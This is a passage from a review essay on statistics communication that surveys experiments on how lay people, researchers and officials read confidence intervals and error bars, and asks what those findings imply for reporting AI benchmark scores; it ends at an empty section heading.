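Correll and Gleicher also object that an error bar's hard end encourages readers to treat every value as either inside or outside the interval. For the model that scored 65 out of 100, the interval ends at about 74%, but plausibility falls steadily as the true accuracy rises from 73% to 75%. Researchers use the term "cliff effect" for a sudden drop in confidence when a result crosses a line like this. The term comes from a 1963 study in which Rosenthal and Gaito asked 19 psychologists how much they trusted results with different p-values.

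In their last experiment, Correll and Gleicher showed 96 lay readers charts of two rivals, such as candidates in a poll, and asked who would win, by how much, and how confident they were. Average confidence fell gradually as the p-value rose, with no sudden drop at 0.05. Bar charts with error bars made people somewhat overconfident. When the lead was not statistically significant, average confidence was 4.42 out of 7 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other displays. People also predicted larger wins with bar charts, averaging 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.54 for gradient plots and 1.43 for violin plots. These differences are statistically reliable but small, and the researchers say their practical effect is hard to determine.

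The clearest measurements of the cliff come from people with statistical training. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) showed 113 researchers results with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8 and asked them to rate, on a slider from 0 to 1, how confident they were that a drug had increased people's weight. The size of the cliff was the drop in confidence between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06. With a flat prior, the probability that the drug increases weight falls only from 98% to 97% between those two values.

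With an ordinary 95% interval, the estimated drop for an average participant was 0.29, almost a third of the scale. With gradient and violin plots, it was about half that, at 0.15. A written result with its p-value produced a smaller drop than the ordinary interval but a larger one than the gradient and violin plots. Of the four groups of disciplines, statistics and machine learning had the largest drop with every display. That group had only 21 people, but it is the closest in any of these experiments to the specialists who read AI evaluations.

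In a follow-up, Helske and colleagues showed 37 researchers separate intervals for a treatment group and a control group, and found no clear cliff. The average drop was 0.07 with ordinary intervals and 0.01 with gradient plots. They suggest that the cliff may be stronger when readers compare an estimate with a fixed value than when they compare two estimates, but acknowledge that the small sample could also explain the difference. If they are right about fixed values, the cliff would matter more for a score near a capability threshold than for a comparison of two models. They also recruited partly through groups that campaign against all-or-nothing readings of statistics, so the cliff may be larger among researchers in general.

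Studies of choices provide some evidence that lay readers also react to the edge of an interval. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people deciding whether to shut off a power line in high winds were more cautious when they saw a 95% interval than when they saw a 50% one. Both intervals can describe the same forecast, but the wider one crosses the danger threshold sooner.

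### Picking the winner

Correll and Gleicher's participants read two error bars much better than the seawater results would suggest. They picked the rival with the higher estimate 95% of the time, with no significant difference between displays, while many people in the seawater experiment gave answers that implied the lower average was ahead. But the two groups answered different questions. Naming the likelier winner only requires comparing the two averages, while saying how many times out of 100 B will beat A requires combining two distributions. Lay readers can evidently name the likelier winner with almost any chart, and animation helps them estimate how often B will win.

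A risk-neutral buyer with no switching costs only needs to know which option is more likely to win, but a company that would have to pay to switch also needs the harder estimate. None of these experiments shows that a company with a better estimate would choose differently. Participants in the jobs experiment lost nothing by choosing the wrong headline, and Correll and Gleicher wrote that testing whether charts change people's actions would require experiments with real-world stakes.

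## Experiments on what lay readers choose

To test whether reading a chart more accurately leads to better choices, researchers give people a decision with costs and prizes, usually with one correct choice, and often pay them according to how well they choose. None of these experiments used AI scores. Some compare people who see the uncertainty with people who see only a single figure. Others compare different displays of uncertainty, or compare people's estimates with their choices. The comparison with a single figure is the most relevant to developers who now publish scores without confidence intervals, but several of the experiments lack it because they showed uncertainty to everyone.

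### Choosing with and without the uncertainty

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a road-salting game to compare choices made with and without probabilities. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), contains detailed results from the game, including an experiment with 304 students. On each of 120 winter nights, players saw a forecast of the lowest temperature. They could salt a town's roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. The money was virtual, but a player who chose well took home about $5 to $10 in cash.

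One group saw only the temperature. Two others also saw the chance of frost, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% cutoff. Forecasts for half the nights had twice the usual error, and players saw either those nights or the more accurate ones first.

LeClerc calculated what each player's choices would cost on average over many nights, which removes the effect of luck, and compared that with the cost of the best choices. The table shows the average excess cost per night in virtual dollars.

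| What players saw | More accurate forecasts first | Less accurate forecasts first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 330 | 316 |
| Temperature and advice | 293 | 276 |
| Temperature and percentage chance of frost | 223 | 309 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | 205 | 283 |

Seeing the chance of frost reduced the excess cost by about a third among the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts, but the four groups did not differ significantly among the 134 who started with the less accurate ones. LeClerc draws the main conclusions from the 150, so the evidence for the benefit is weaker than it first appears. A run of bad forecasts at the start seems to have harmed players' later choices, whatever forecast information they saw.

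One result closely resembles the earlier example of a developer deciding on safeguards, in which a score of 70% justified safeguards after a small test but not after a large one. When the forecast error doubled, the forecast temperatures stayed the same but frost became more likely. LeClerc looked at 22 nights on which salting was correct at both levels of error. Players who saw the chance of frost salted on 64% of those nights when the error was low and 72% when it was high. Players who saw only the temperature or the advice salted less often when the error was high (58%, down from 63%), although frost was more likely. Without a figure for the uncertainty, they apparently treated a less reliable forecast as a reason not to salt.

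The probabilities did not help when the risk was small but still large enough to justify salting. When the chance of frost was 17% to 23%, players who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Players who saw the percentage were waiting for a higher chance of frost than the costs justified. They did better than the temperature group when the chance was 10% to 16%, salting needlessly on 10% of those nights, compared with 30%. When LeClerc asked about strategy, only two of the 155 people who saw the chance of frost mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. The few in this group who named a cutoff put it at 31% on average.

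This is a concern for dangerous-capability scores. In the safeguards example, the chance of exceeding the threshold was 4.8%, above the correct cutoff of 3.2%, so a reader who treated that chance as negligible would leave out safeguards that the model needed. Telling people the right answer may not solve the problem. The computer's advice did not significantly reduce the cost of players' choices. In a follow-up experiment, it made no significant difference when LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice, although the advice did reduce errors close to the cutoff.

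Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) ran the bus experiment that Wu and colleagues later re-examined, and reported it in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They analysed results from 408 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom used one of ten versions of a phone app to decide when to reach a bus stop. Participants earned coins for extra minutes at home or at an event and for time at their destination, and lost coins for minutes waiting at the stop. The coins were converted into a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40, on top of a fixed payment of $1.25. Each participant chose arrival times for up to 40 buses and learned after each choice whether they had caught the bus. The correct choice was the arrival time with the highest expected payoff.

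By the last bus in the experiment, people who saw a quantile dotplot with 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8). The dotplot group's choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than the other group's. People who saw only the most likely time earned about 92% of the best possible payoff, no better than Wu and colleagues' hypothetical participant who ignores the charts.

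The dotplot's advantage grew with practice. Over the 40 buses, people's choices improved by about 5 points with the best displays but hardly at all with a single arrival time. Someone deciding whether to release or buy an AI model gets far less practice and may never learn whether a different choice would have been better.

At least five sets of experiments, including Joslyn and LeClerc's game and the bus experiment, have compared choices made with and without a statement of uncertainty. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised the original road-salting game in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (2006), and Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn adapted it in 2009. According to LeClerc, people in both studies made better decisions overall when they saw the uncertainty, although in the 2009 study the benefit again disappeared at low probabilities where salting was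 still correct. Joslyn and Grounds made the same comparison for more complicated weather decisions in *The use of uncertainty forecasts in complex decision tasks* (2015).

The five studies are not fully independent, since three share an author, Joslyn, and four concern the weather. Each asked people about a single future event, such as tonight's temperature or the next bus. None tested a confidence interval around an average, which is what a benchmark score needs. The studies support the general idea that lay people can use information about uncertainty to make better choices, but they don't directly test whether adding a confidence interval to an AI score would help.

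### How the display affects the choice

In the bus experiment, the display most like an AI report's error bar was an interval plot, which marked the middle 50% and the middle 95% of likely arrival times. It was among the weakest displays. Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model predicted that, even at the last bus, some choices made with the interval plot would earn less than 70% of the best payoff. It predicted the same for some choices made with only a single arrival time.

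A cumulative curve did almost as well as the 50-dot plot. For each minute, it showed the chance that the bus had not yet come, which is what someone deciding when to leave needs to know. People chose better with this curve than with the more familiar interval plot, although designers often assume that such curves are too difficult for the public. A developer could draw the same kind of curve for a dangerous-capability score. For the model that scored 70% with a standard error of 6 points, the curve would fall to 4.8% at the 80% threshold. Readers could look up the figure for a different threshold, but they would still have to decide what chance was too high.

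Some versions of the app gave the uncertainty in words, as the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. This worked about as well as a 20-dot plot when the stated chance was 99% and nearly as well when it was 60%. When it was 85%, people chose little better than those who saw no uncertainty, and they barely improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues think this is because each message gave only one probability level, which suits some decisions and not others. A rider who must catch the bus needs a different level from one who would just be late for lunch. The researchers saw no reason to expect 99% or 60% to work better than 85% in other settings.

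A report that prints only 95% intervals has the same limitation. The power-line task run by Fygenson and colleagues shows how much the confidence level could matter. Participants gained 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents to shut the power off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on in dangerous wind. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, leaving the power on earns 5 − 15p cents on average and shutting it off earns 5p − 2 cents, so shutting it off is better when p is above 35%.

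A reader might shut off the power whenever the interval crosses the danger line. With a 50% interval, a quarter of the possible outcomes lie above the top, so this reader would act once the chance of danger exceeds about 25%. With a 95% interval, the reader would act at about 2.5%. Fygenson and colleagues used forecasts with a 0, 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% chance of danger, so this rule gives the correct answer every time with a 50% interval. With a 95% interval, it would cut off the power needlessly when the chance was 5% or 25%. This could explain why people in the earlier power-line experiments were more cautious when they saw 95% intervals, and it means that a more cautious choice isn't necessarily a better one.

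### Uncertainty about the average and about each outcome

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested confidence intervals around averages. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled rival, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longer slide. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Slides with either boulder had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. For a risk-neutral player, renting it was worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50), or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

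One group saw a 95% confidence interval around each average. Because the averages came from 1,000 slides, these intervals extended only about 1 metre either side, which made the two boulders look completely different. Another group saw intervals that covered 95% of individual slides. These extended 30 metres either side and overlapped almost entirely.

In the first experiment, which had 1,743 people after exclusions, those who saw confidence intervals offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars for the special boulder and expected to win 86% of the time. Those who saw the spread of individual slides offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time. Both groups overestimated the boulder's value, but the confidence intervals made the error much larger. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap in average offers to 72 versus 54 Ice Dollars.

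A second experiment, with 1,830 people, added two more displays. When the special boulder had the same small advantage, the average offers were:

- 88 Ice Dollars with confidence intervals
- 70 with the same confidence intervals on an axis long enough to show the full range of slides
- 52 with the spread of individual slides
- 49 with a hypothetical outcome plot that showed one slide of each boulder per frame

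The last two displays did not differ significantly in what people would pay or how often they expected to win. In the seawater experiment, animation had been far better than error bars showing the spread of individual results. Here a still chart of the spread did about as well as animation, so the benefit seems to have come from showing individual outcomes rather than from the movement.

Other participants in the second experiment saw a special boulder that slid 116 metres on average, won 76% of the time and was worth 65 Ice Dollars. People who saw individual slides, still or animated, offered close to that on average, while people who saw confidence intervals offered too much. Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the advantage. The true chance of winning was 19 percentage points higher than with the weaker special boulder, but people's estimates were only 3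 points higher with ordinary confidence intervals and 10 points higher with the other two displays.

Hofman and colleagues paid every participant a flat fee, so a bad offer didn't reduce anyone's pay. The slider for making an offer started at 250, which may have raised offers in every group. The experiment shows that confidence intervals can mislead people about individual outcomes, but because everyone saw some form of uncertainty, it can't show whether those people would have done better or worse with the two averages alone.

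Whether the result is a problem for AI scores depends on the reader. A company that will send a model millions of questions cares about average accuracy, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that average is. Someone with one difficult question is more like the boulder player. In the earlier example of two models tested on 400 questions, the interval around model B's lead narrowly excluded zero, yet the models did equally well on 92% of the questions. A larger test would narrow the interval and make B's lead look more decisive, but someone asking one question would still be unlikely to notice a difference. A developer could report the percentage of questions on which the models did equally well next to the interval.

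### Better estimates and better choices

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, asked 622 people for both estimates and choices. This was the fantasy-sports experiment in which, according to Wu and colleagues, people had a real incentive to use the charts. Participants saw a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player in the hope of winning a $3.17 million award.

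Each person saw one of four displays: intervals covering 95% of possible scores, hypothetical outcome plots, quantile dotplots, or density plots, which are smooth curves that peak over the most likely scores. In half the trials, a vertical line marked the average of each distribution.

Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of the award. Paying for the player was worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than 1/3.17, or about 31.5 percentage points, to above 81.5%. With these distributions, that meant the team had to score more with the player than without more than 74% of the time.

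People made the best estimates with quantile dotplots. When the averages were unmarked, their estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, compared with 12.4 for density plots, 14.0 for the animation and 14.8 for intervals. But they made the best choices with density plots that didn't mark the average, whether the scores varied a little or a lot. Dotplots with the average marked did as well only when the scores varied little, and intervals without the average did as well only when the scores varied a lot.

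Part of the explanation is that the two tasks needed different information. The estimate required comparing the two distributions. The choice depended on how much of the new distribution lay above the score needed for the award, which was marked by a line on the chart. Of the 442 people who described their strategy clearly enough to classify, 36% said they looked at how much lay beyond that line, which was the best clue for the choice but the wrong one for the estimate. Kale and colleagues also suggest that people may give the same probability a different weight when they act on it. Many participants who estimated poorly chose well, but only the choices affected pay, so people may have taken more care over them.

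Most people also used a shortcut that ignored the uncertainty. About 62% said they judged how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention how widely each one spread, while only 8% said they took the spread into account. All the charts had the same axis, so a valuable player looked unimpressive when scores varied little, and a mediocre one looked impressive when they varied a lot. In the high-variation charts, the average person was willing to pay once the player raised the chance of winning to about 72%, below the 81.5% that justified the cost, and none of the displays removed this error.

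Marking the average made little difference to people's estimates and, on average across the displays, made their choices slightly worse. It moved the point at which people were willing to pay about 2 points further from the correct one, towards too much caution when scores varied little and towards too little caution when they varied a lot. With the low-variation dotplot, however, the line corrected a tendency to buy too readily. Kale and colleagues think the line encourages people to judge by distance, though many do so anyway. Of the people who started with marked averages and relied on them, two-thirds kept trying to estimate the averages after the lines were removed.

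These results don't mean that developers should print only an interval, because every chart in the experiment showed the uncertainty and most readers of an AI report want the score itself. Readers' reliance on distance is a more practical concern, because the developer chooses the axis. On a chart that runs from 70% to 75%, a 3-point lead fills more than half the height, with or without error bars. Hofman and colleagues' longer axis reduced the average offer from 88 to 70, which suggests that the scale can change how much people will pay.

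*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) gave the judgment task and the decision task to different people. Participants saw five options, each with a cost, a possible profit and a chance of success. The options were either players for a sports team or aid organisations that might deliver goods to war orphans. One option was always to do nothing. Half the participants said which option was best, and the others said which they chose. The researchers scored both answers by the expected value of the option named.

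The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference between those who made a choice and those who made a judgement, perhaps because so many people got everything right. In a harder version with 301 people, the choice group did somewhat better. The judgement group picked the do-nothing option more often, which may explain the gap. Oral and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because they tested many hypotheses without correcting for multiple comparisons, and because the two experiments' results did not clearly differ. A 2017 study by Dimara and colleagues had found the opposite, that people choosing a house for themselves were less accurate than people choosing one for a client.

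Oral and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot safely substitute judgements for decisions. But their "judgement" was a recommendation, not an estimate of a probability, so the experiment mainly tested the wording of the question. They also paid participants a fixed amount and avoided telling them what counted as a correct answer. By Hullman, Kale and Hartline's standard for such experiments, participants who preferred a safer option with a lower expected value had not necessarily made a mistake. The fantasy-sports experiment, in which participants were told the prizes and paid for their choices, is therefore stronger evidence that the chart people read most accurately may not be the one that helps them choose best.

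## Experiments on researchers and officials, and what does not carry over from lay readers

Many people who read AI scores have more training than the lay participants in these experiments. Engineers who choose a model and evaluators who test it usually know what a standard error is, and officials often have colleagues who do. The results from lay readers may still apply to them, because some mistakes persist despite training. Helske and colleagues found that researchers still react sharply to the edge of an interval. Experiments on psychologists, doctors, data scientists and development officials have found other mistakes, though none of these experiments used AI scores.

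### Comparing two error bars

For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to a website that showed two averages with error bars. The 473 who responded were asked to adjust the figure until the averages seemed just far enough apart to differ significantly (p < 0.05). Belia and colleagues concluded from the answers that many leading researchers seriously misunderstand how error bars relate to statistical significance.

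Researchers did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars, which have to be read differently. Suppose two models answer separate sets of questions and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The scores differ significantly once the gap between them reaches about 5.5 points. At that point the 95% intervals still overlap, but the standard error bars do not. A reader who calls a difference significant only when the bars no longer touch would require a gap of 7.8 points with confidence intervals, but only 4 points with standard error bars, and a 4-point gap has a p-value of about 0.16.

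The researchers also underestimated how much it matters whether the two averages come from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. Comparing two AI models on the same questions is like the second case, so readers cannot tell which model is better from a separate error bar for each.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo applies this research to AI charts. His example is a chart in which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap any other. The bars extend one standard error each way, and when he roughly doubles them to make 95% intervals, they overlap. Arawjo notes that a slight overlap doesn't rule out a significant difference. He based his argument on studies of scientists and lay readers, and did not test how AI developers read the chart.

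### Explaining what an interval means

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, asked psychologists what they could conclude from a confidence interval. In their questionnaire, a professor runs an experiment and reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. Participants marked six statements about the result as true or false. All six were false under the strict definition of a confidence interval, and the instructions warned that every statement might be false.

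The participants were 120 researchers at three Dutch universities, 34 master's students, and 442 first-year students who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference. The table lists shortened versions of the statements and the share of first-year students and researchers who accepted each one.

| Statement | First-year students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the true average is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 38% |
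| The chance that the true average is exactly 0 is below 5% | 55% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true average is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 86% |
| The chance that the true average is between 0.1 and 0.4 is 95% | 58% | 59% |
| One can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, it would be between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 58% |

Researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six false statements, and first-year students accepted 3.51. Tossing a coin would have led to accepting three on average. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Researchers' self-rated experience of statistics had a correlation of 0.04 with the number of statements they accepted (99% interval −0.20 to 0.27), so experience might help a little, but probably not much.

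Miller and Ulrich objected that people may have understood some of the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended their original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. A Bayesian with a flat prior could reasonably accept the first five statements, which gives the objection some support. But a different reading cannot easily explain one contradiction in the answers. If there is a 95% chance that the average is between 0.1 and 0.4, there must be at least a 95% chance that it is above 0. Yet 59% of researchers accepted the first of these claims and only 38% accepted the second, so at least 21% accepted the first without the second. At least 7% of first-year students did the same.

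This kind of misunderstanding may do little harm to decisions. A reader who thinks there is a 95% chance that the true score is inside the interval will make the same calculation about safeguards as the developer with a flat prior in the earlier example. Arawjo calls the distinction between the two interpretations largely irrelevant to practical decisions. Hoekstra and colleagues disagree, and consider it a mistake to treat confidence intervals and credible intervals as interchangeable even when the numbers match.

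Believing that every value inside an interval is equally plausible could also change the decision. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kalinowski in which a third of graduate students believed this. The model that scored 70% with a standard error of 6 points has a 95% interval from about 58% to 82%. Under a normal curve, the chance that its true score is above 80% is 4.8%, but a reader who spreads the 95% evenly across the interval would put that chance at 9.6%. If leaving out needed safeguards is ten times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, safeguards are justified when that chance exceeds 9.1%, so this reader would add safeguards that the correct calculation does not justify.

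Intervals may still be better than significance tests, the usual alternative in research papers. Fidler and Loftus found in 2009 that students wrongly concluded there was no effect less often when they saw intervals than when they saw significance tests. About 30% of the students still made that mistake when an interval included the value for no effect. In AI reports, the alternative is often a score with no statistics at all, which these studies did not examine.

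### Confusing a precise average with a predictable outcome

In the boulder experiment by Hofman and colleagues, lay participants who saw confidence intervals around two averages greatly overestimated how often the better boulder would win. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, tested whether experts make the same mistake. They ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty about the averages, the spread of individual outcomes, or both.

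Experts who saw only the uncertainty about the averages significantly overestimated treatment effects. Those who also saw the spread of outcomes judged the results more accurately, and their other impressions of the findings stayed the same on average.

*Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (Eckles, 2023) describes the main example shown to the data scientists and faculty, a study of violent video games. People who had played Wolfenstein 3D gave their opponents longer blasts of noise than people who had played the nonviolent game Myst, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But the averages were 6.81 and 6.65 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.52. By those figures, a randomly chosen Wolfenstein player would have given a longer blast than a randomly chosen Myst player only about 59% of the time.

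Eckles accepts that experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, but he criticizes this last quantity, the probability of superiority, which the researchers used as one of their measures. It compares two randomly chosen people, so it can give the wrong answer about how many people a treatment helps. In an example he takes from Hand (1992), three patients would score 5, 1 and 3 without a treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. The treatment helps two of the three, but a random treated patient scores higher than a random untreated one only a third of the time. Eckles also doubts that someone choosing a treatment normally needs to consider the spread of outcomes. Hullman, a co-author of the boulder experiment, replied under his post that the importance of the spread depends on the decision and the stakes.

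The measure is less misleading for a benchmark with right-or-wrong answers. In the earlier comparison, model A scored 71% and model B scored 74% on the same 400 questions. If B wins a question when only B is right, and a tie counts as half a win, B wins 51.5% of the time. The figure would be the same if each model got a different random question. An expert who made the mistake that Zhang and colleagues found would expect B to win more often than that.

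Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting individual data points next to the averages. That would add nothing on a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, because the score already gives the share of right and wrong answers. It would be more useful for an AI test with graded results, such as completion times or essay marks.

### How officials weigh precision

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether officials give more weight to precise results than to imprecise ones. They recruited participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where government officials and researchers plan evaluations of development programmes. The survey could run only during breaks, and 162 of the 526 eligible attendees completed it. The experiment also included staff at the two banks' headquarters.

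Participants read about a programme and assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw evaluation results and assigned the probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied the estimates and the width of the confidence intervals, so they could compare each person's change in beliefs with the change Bayesian statistics would require.

The Bayesian rule is the one the company used earlier to discount a new model's lead. It gave the lead a weight of 0.8 when the standard error was 1.5 points, and 0.5 when it was 3 points.

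Vivalt and Coville found that people's weights changed less with the width of the interval than this rule requires, a bias they call variance neglect. A reader with this bias might give both results a weight of 0.7 and so expect a gain of 2.1 points from a 3-point lead, whichever interval was shown. If switching were worthwhile only for a gain of more than 2 points, the reader would switch in both cases, although only the more precise result justifies it.

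People also changed their minds more after good news than after bad news. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. They would also be too confident, with a 95% range 31% narrower than the Bayesian's. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in either bias.

In Vivalt and Coville's experiments, people responded more to precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. They also responded more to new results when the confidence interval came with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the distribution. For an AI report, this suggests printing the number of questions beside the interval, although that number would overstate the information in a test whose questions come in groups.

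Other research suggests that officials notice a study's size more readily than some other signs of quality. Nakajima found that education policymakers preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. Evidence changed their beliefs substantially and lastingly only when they read a short, accessible explanation of how researchers had produced it. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an experiment in which strong evidence raised policymakers' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. The strong evidence came from several large studies and the weak evidence from single small studies or anecdotes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of precision from that of the source.

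Vivalt and Coville measured people's beliefs about a programme, which may not match their decisions about funding it. Of these experiments, theirs is still the closest to a test of intervals on AI scores, because it concerned uncertainty about an average and included people who advise on real programmes.

### The missing experiment on AI scores

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment comparing the choices that engineers, evaluators, buyers or officials make when shown AI scores with and without intervals. Research on intervals in AI evaluation has focused on how to calculate them. Arawjo's paper on evalstats contributes new statistical tests, simulations, software and three worked demonstrations, but no experiment on readers. It describes judging overlapping error bars by eye as a common way to decide whether the top-scoring AI system is really the best, but does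 not measure how often this misleads people.

Designers of AI charts already rely on experiments with other readers and data. Arawjo chose gradient plots for evalstats because Correll and Gleicher's online participants made better judgements with them than with bar charts. In his post on error bars, he proposes a gradient plot that is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval.

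Evidence from professionals on such a design is mixed. In Helske and colleagues' study, gradient plots roughly halved the cliff effect among researchers. But *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study of teachers who used blur or colour to judge the uncertainty of test scores, a task much like reading a benchmark. Most teachers found these displays confusing. The displays either had no effect on the teachers' decisions or made them misinterpret the uncertainty.

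The wider literature on charts has the same gap. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues) surveyed 86 evaluations of uncertainty displays published between 1987 and 2018. Their subjects included maps, weather, health and transit, but not AI evaluation, which was a much smaller field at the time. The survey divided the evaluations into 372 "evaluation paths", each tracing one measurement from the research question to the analysis. The table shows how many paths had certain features, some of which overlap.

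| Feature of the evaluation | Paths out of 372 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two or more uncertainty displays | 255 | 68.5% |
| Included a display with no uncertainty | 98 | 26.3% |
| Examined user characteristics such as expertise or location | 53 | 14.2% |
| Asked people for a decision | 31 | 8.3% |
| Judged decisions against a rational standard | 14 | 3.8% |

Researchers have mostly asked which uncertainty display people read best. A developer who publishes only a score needs to know whether adding an interval would be better than nothing, and only about a quarter of the paths included that comparison. Accuracy was the intended benefit about ten times as often as better decisions were. Hullman and colleagues recommend that evaluators include a version with no uncertainty and one that states it in text. An experiment on AI scores would need both, since a margin of error in a caption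 is one of the easiest things a developer could add.

The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) varies several features of the evidence for a programme at once and measures how policymakers trade them off. One of its questions is whether people are more likely to recommend testing a programme when the evidence mentions a high cost than when it doesn't mention cost. Researchers could study confidence intervals in the same way, by including them in some descriptions of AI models and leaving them out of others.

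### What training changes

The finding that lay readers misread intervals carries over best, because trained readers misread them too. Researchers had trouble comparing error bars and explaining intervals, and experts in three professions confused averages with outcomes. The participants most similar to AI evaluators were Zhang and colleagues' data scientists and the 21 researchers in statistics and machine learning in Helske and colleagues' experiment, who had the largest cliff of any group. That AI evaluators make the same mistakes is an inference, but it would be surprising if they made none of them.

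General training in statistics may help less than practice at the particular task. *A randomized trial in a massive online open course* found that people don't know what a statistically significant relationship looks like on a chart but can learn. Vivalt and Coville cite studies in which teaching policymakers econometrics or giving them decision aids had some success in improving their use of evidence. An evaluation team could therefore train its staff on the charts it uses. Without such practice, overconfidence might also be a problem, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that scientists and statisticians may be even more likely than lay people to trust their own reasoning too much.

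The size of the benefit from an interval carries over less well, because it depends on how much harm each mistake does, which choices are available and what the reader already knows. The savings from the road-salting game therefore can't be applied to AI scores.

### Many models and many tests

Most experiments on lay readers offered one comparison or one action, and the researchers knew the true probabilities. A person reading an AI leaderboard may have to choose among ten models, which makes 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the reader tested every pair at the 5% level, on average a little over two pairs would differ significantly by chance.

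The top score would also tend to be too high. If each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good models would score about 3 points above its true accuracy on average. Choosing that model would not harm a risk-neutral buyer, since the others are no better, but a buyer who paid to switch to it because of its apparent lead would lose money.

These figures come from arithmetic, and no experiment has measured how AI readers respond to the problem. They imply that a leaderboard reader may need information about uncertainty more than a lay participant choosing between two options, and that one interval per model gives the reader less of the information needed. The simplest correction for 45 comparisons would make the interval around each difference about two-thirds wider. Arawjo considers that correction too strict when models answer the same questions.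 His software adjusts the intervals with other methods and groups statistically tied models into bands.

Different tests also measure different abilities. A lay participant in the bus experiment had one payoff to maximize, while a buyer might have to weigh a model's lead in mathematics against its lower score in programming. An interval on each score doesn't help the buyer decide how much each ability matters.

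### Prior beliefs and access to the data

Participants in the lay games usually knew little beyond the display and the rules, whereas a technical reader may have used the developer's previous model for months and seen its scores on other tests. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, policymakers began with higher expectations of programmes than researchers did, and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. This is direct evidence that professionals differ in their prior beliefs, but not that AI readers differ in the same way.

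An interval can be useless to a reader with strong prior beliefs. Suppose an engineer is fairly sure that two models are about equally good, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the true gap. After measuring a 3-point lead, the engineer should expect a gain of 0.9 points if the standard error is 1.5, or 0.3 points if it is 3. If switching is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 2 points, the engineer should keep the current model in both cases. A company with the looser prior in the earlier example should switch if the standard error is 1.5 but not if it is 3.

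Technical readers may also be able to request the model's answers to individual questions, or run the test themselves. They could then calculate a paired interval for the difference between two scores, which separate error bars cannot show. They would rely less on the printed interval for their final choice, though it could still show them that more data was worth requesting. No experiment has tested how often readers of AI evaluations request this data or rerun the test. The researchers who took part in Belia and colleagues' experiment did not appreciate why paired data matters, so some technical readers may not know that they need to ask for it.

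### Groups, advisers and written rules

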